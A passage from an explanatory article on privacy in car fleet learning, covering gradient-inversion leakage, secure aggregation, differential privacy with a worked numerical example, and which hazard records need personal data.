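Real networks have many layers, so simple division no longer recovers the whole image. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) describes another method, which starts with random noise in place of the image, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the noise until its gradient matches the one received. For small images and small batches, the result could match the original almost pixel for pixel. Averaging over many images makes this much harder. So does letting the car train for many steps before it sends an update, which means that a car sending one update after a month of driving reveals far less than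 one sending an update after every junction.

Another protection, called secure aggregation, hides each car's update from the server. The cars agree on random numbers that add up to zero, and each adds its number to its update. If the three cars in the example use +5, −2 and −3, they send 5.01, −2.03 and −2.97. None of these reveals a car's update on its own, but their sum is still 0.01. However, the server can't inspect suspicious updates either. Someone who controls a few cars could send harmful updates, and the usual defence of comparing each car's update with the others becomes much harder.

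The sum may still reveal something about one car, particularly if few cars take part. Differential privacy addresses this by having the server limit how much each car can contribute, then add enough random noise to hide whether a given car took part.

In the example, suppose the server caps each car's change at 0.1, counts the cars equally, and adds noise with a typical size of 0.1 to the total. The average of the three changes is about 0.017, and the noise in that average is 0.1/3, or 0.033, which is about twice as large. With 10,000 cars, the noise in the average falls to 0.00001, which is far too small to hide a change of 0.017 shared by most cars.

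A large fleet can therefore have both privacy and accuracy when it learns something common, but it does much worse with rare events. If only one car of the 10,000 has driven through a flooded underpass, its contribution to the total is at most 0.1, no larger than the noise. The method hides such contributions by design, because an observer who could detect the flooded underpass in the total could also detect that this car had been there. Each additional round of training reveals a little more, so the company has to add more noise or stop sooner.

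The main fleets do not appear to train models in customers' cars. Tesla and Waymo describe collecting recordings centrally, and Mobileye collects summaries from customers' vehicles and video from test cars. NVIDIA has described a more practical commercial use of the approach, in which data centres in different countries each keep their own country's footage and exchange only updates to the model. This could suit a carmaker that can't take video out of China, although the updates still cross the border and regulators may want to know what they reveal. It does less for people the cars film, because the footage still leaves the car and the company's staff can still watch it.

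### Which memories of hazards need personal data

The lasting record of a pothole needs only a position, a type, a time and a count of the cars that found it, none of which has to identify anyone. The server needs the cars' identifiers only while it checks that their reports are independent, and it can delete the identifiers long before a crew fills the hole. The same is true of ice, floodwater and closed lanes. A report from a quiet street in the middle of the night can still point to the one resident who was out. Delaying the report until a second car has passed would help protect that resident's privacy, but the second car would get no warning. The safety benefit probably justifies the small loss of privacy when the hazard is ice, but waiting may be better when it is a shallow pothole.

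To remember how to reach a place, the system has to learn from the last few hundred metres of real trips, the part that reveals where people live, work and see a doctor. It can discard the individual trips after counting them, and it can leave private homes out of the shared map, since few strangers need to know how best to reach them.

Parking preferences and usual routes are personal and benefit only one household, so they can stay in the car. An owner who wants to carry them over to a new car could store them in an encrypted form that the company can't read. Tesla says it encrypts some vehicle data this way.

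Of the things a car learns, general driving skill is the hardest to separate from personal data. A network learns to avoid cyclists from recordings of cyclists who were never asked for permission. Blurring, short clips and in-car labelling can reduce what the company holds, and federated learning could reduce it further, but engineers would then find it harder to investigate the rare failures that matter most. Drivers most often ask for the car to remember a specific hazard, such as the hole on Mill Street. That takes far less personal data than training a car to recognise a hole it has not encountered before.
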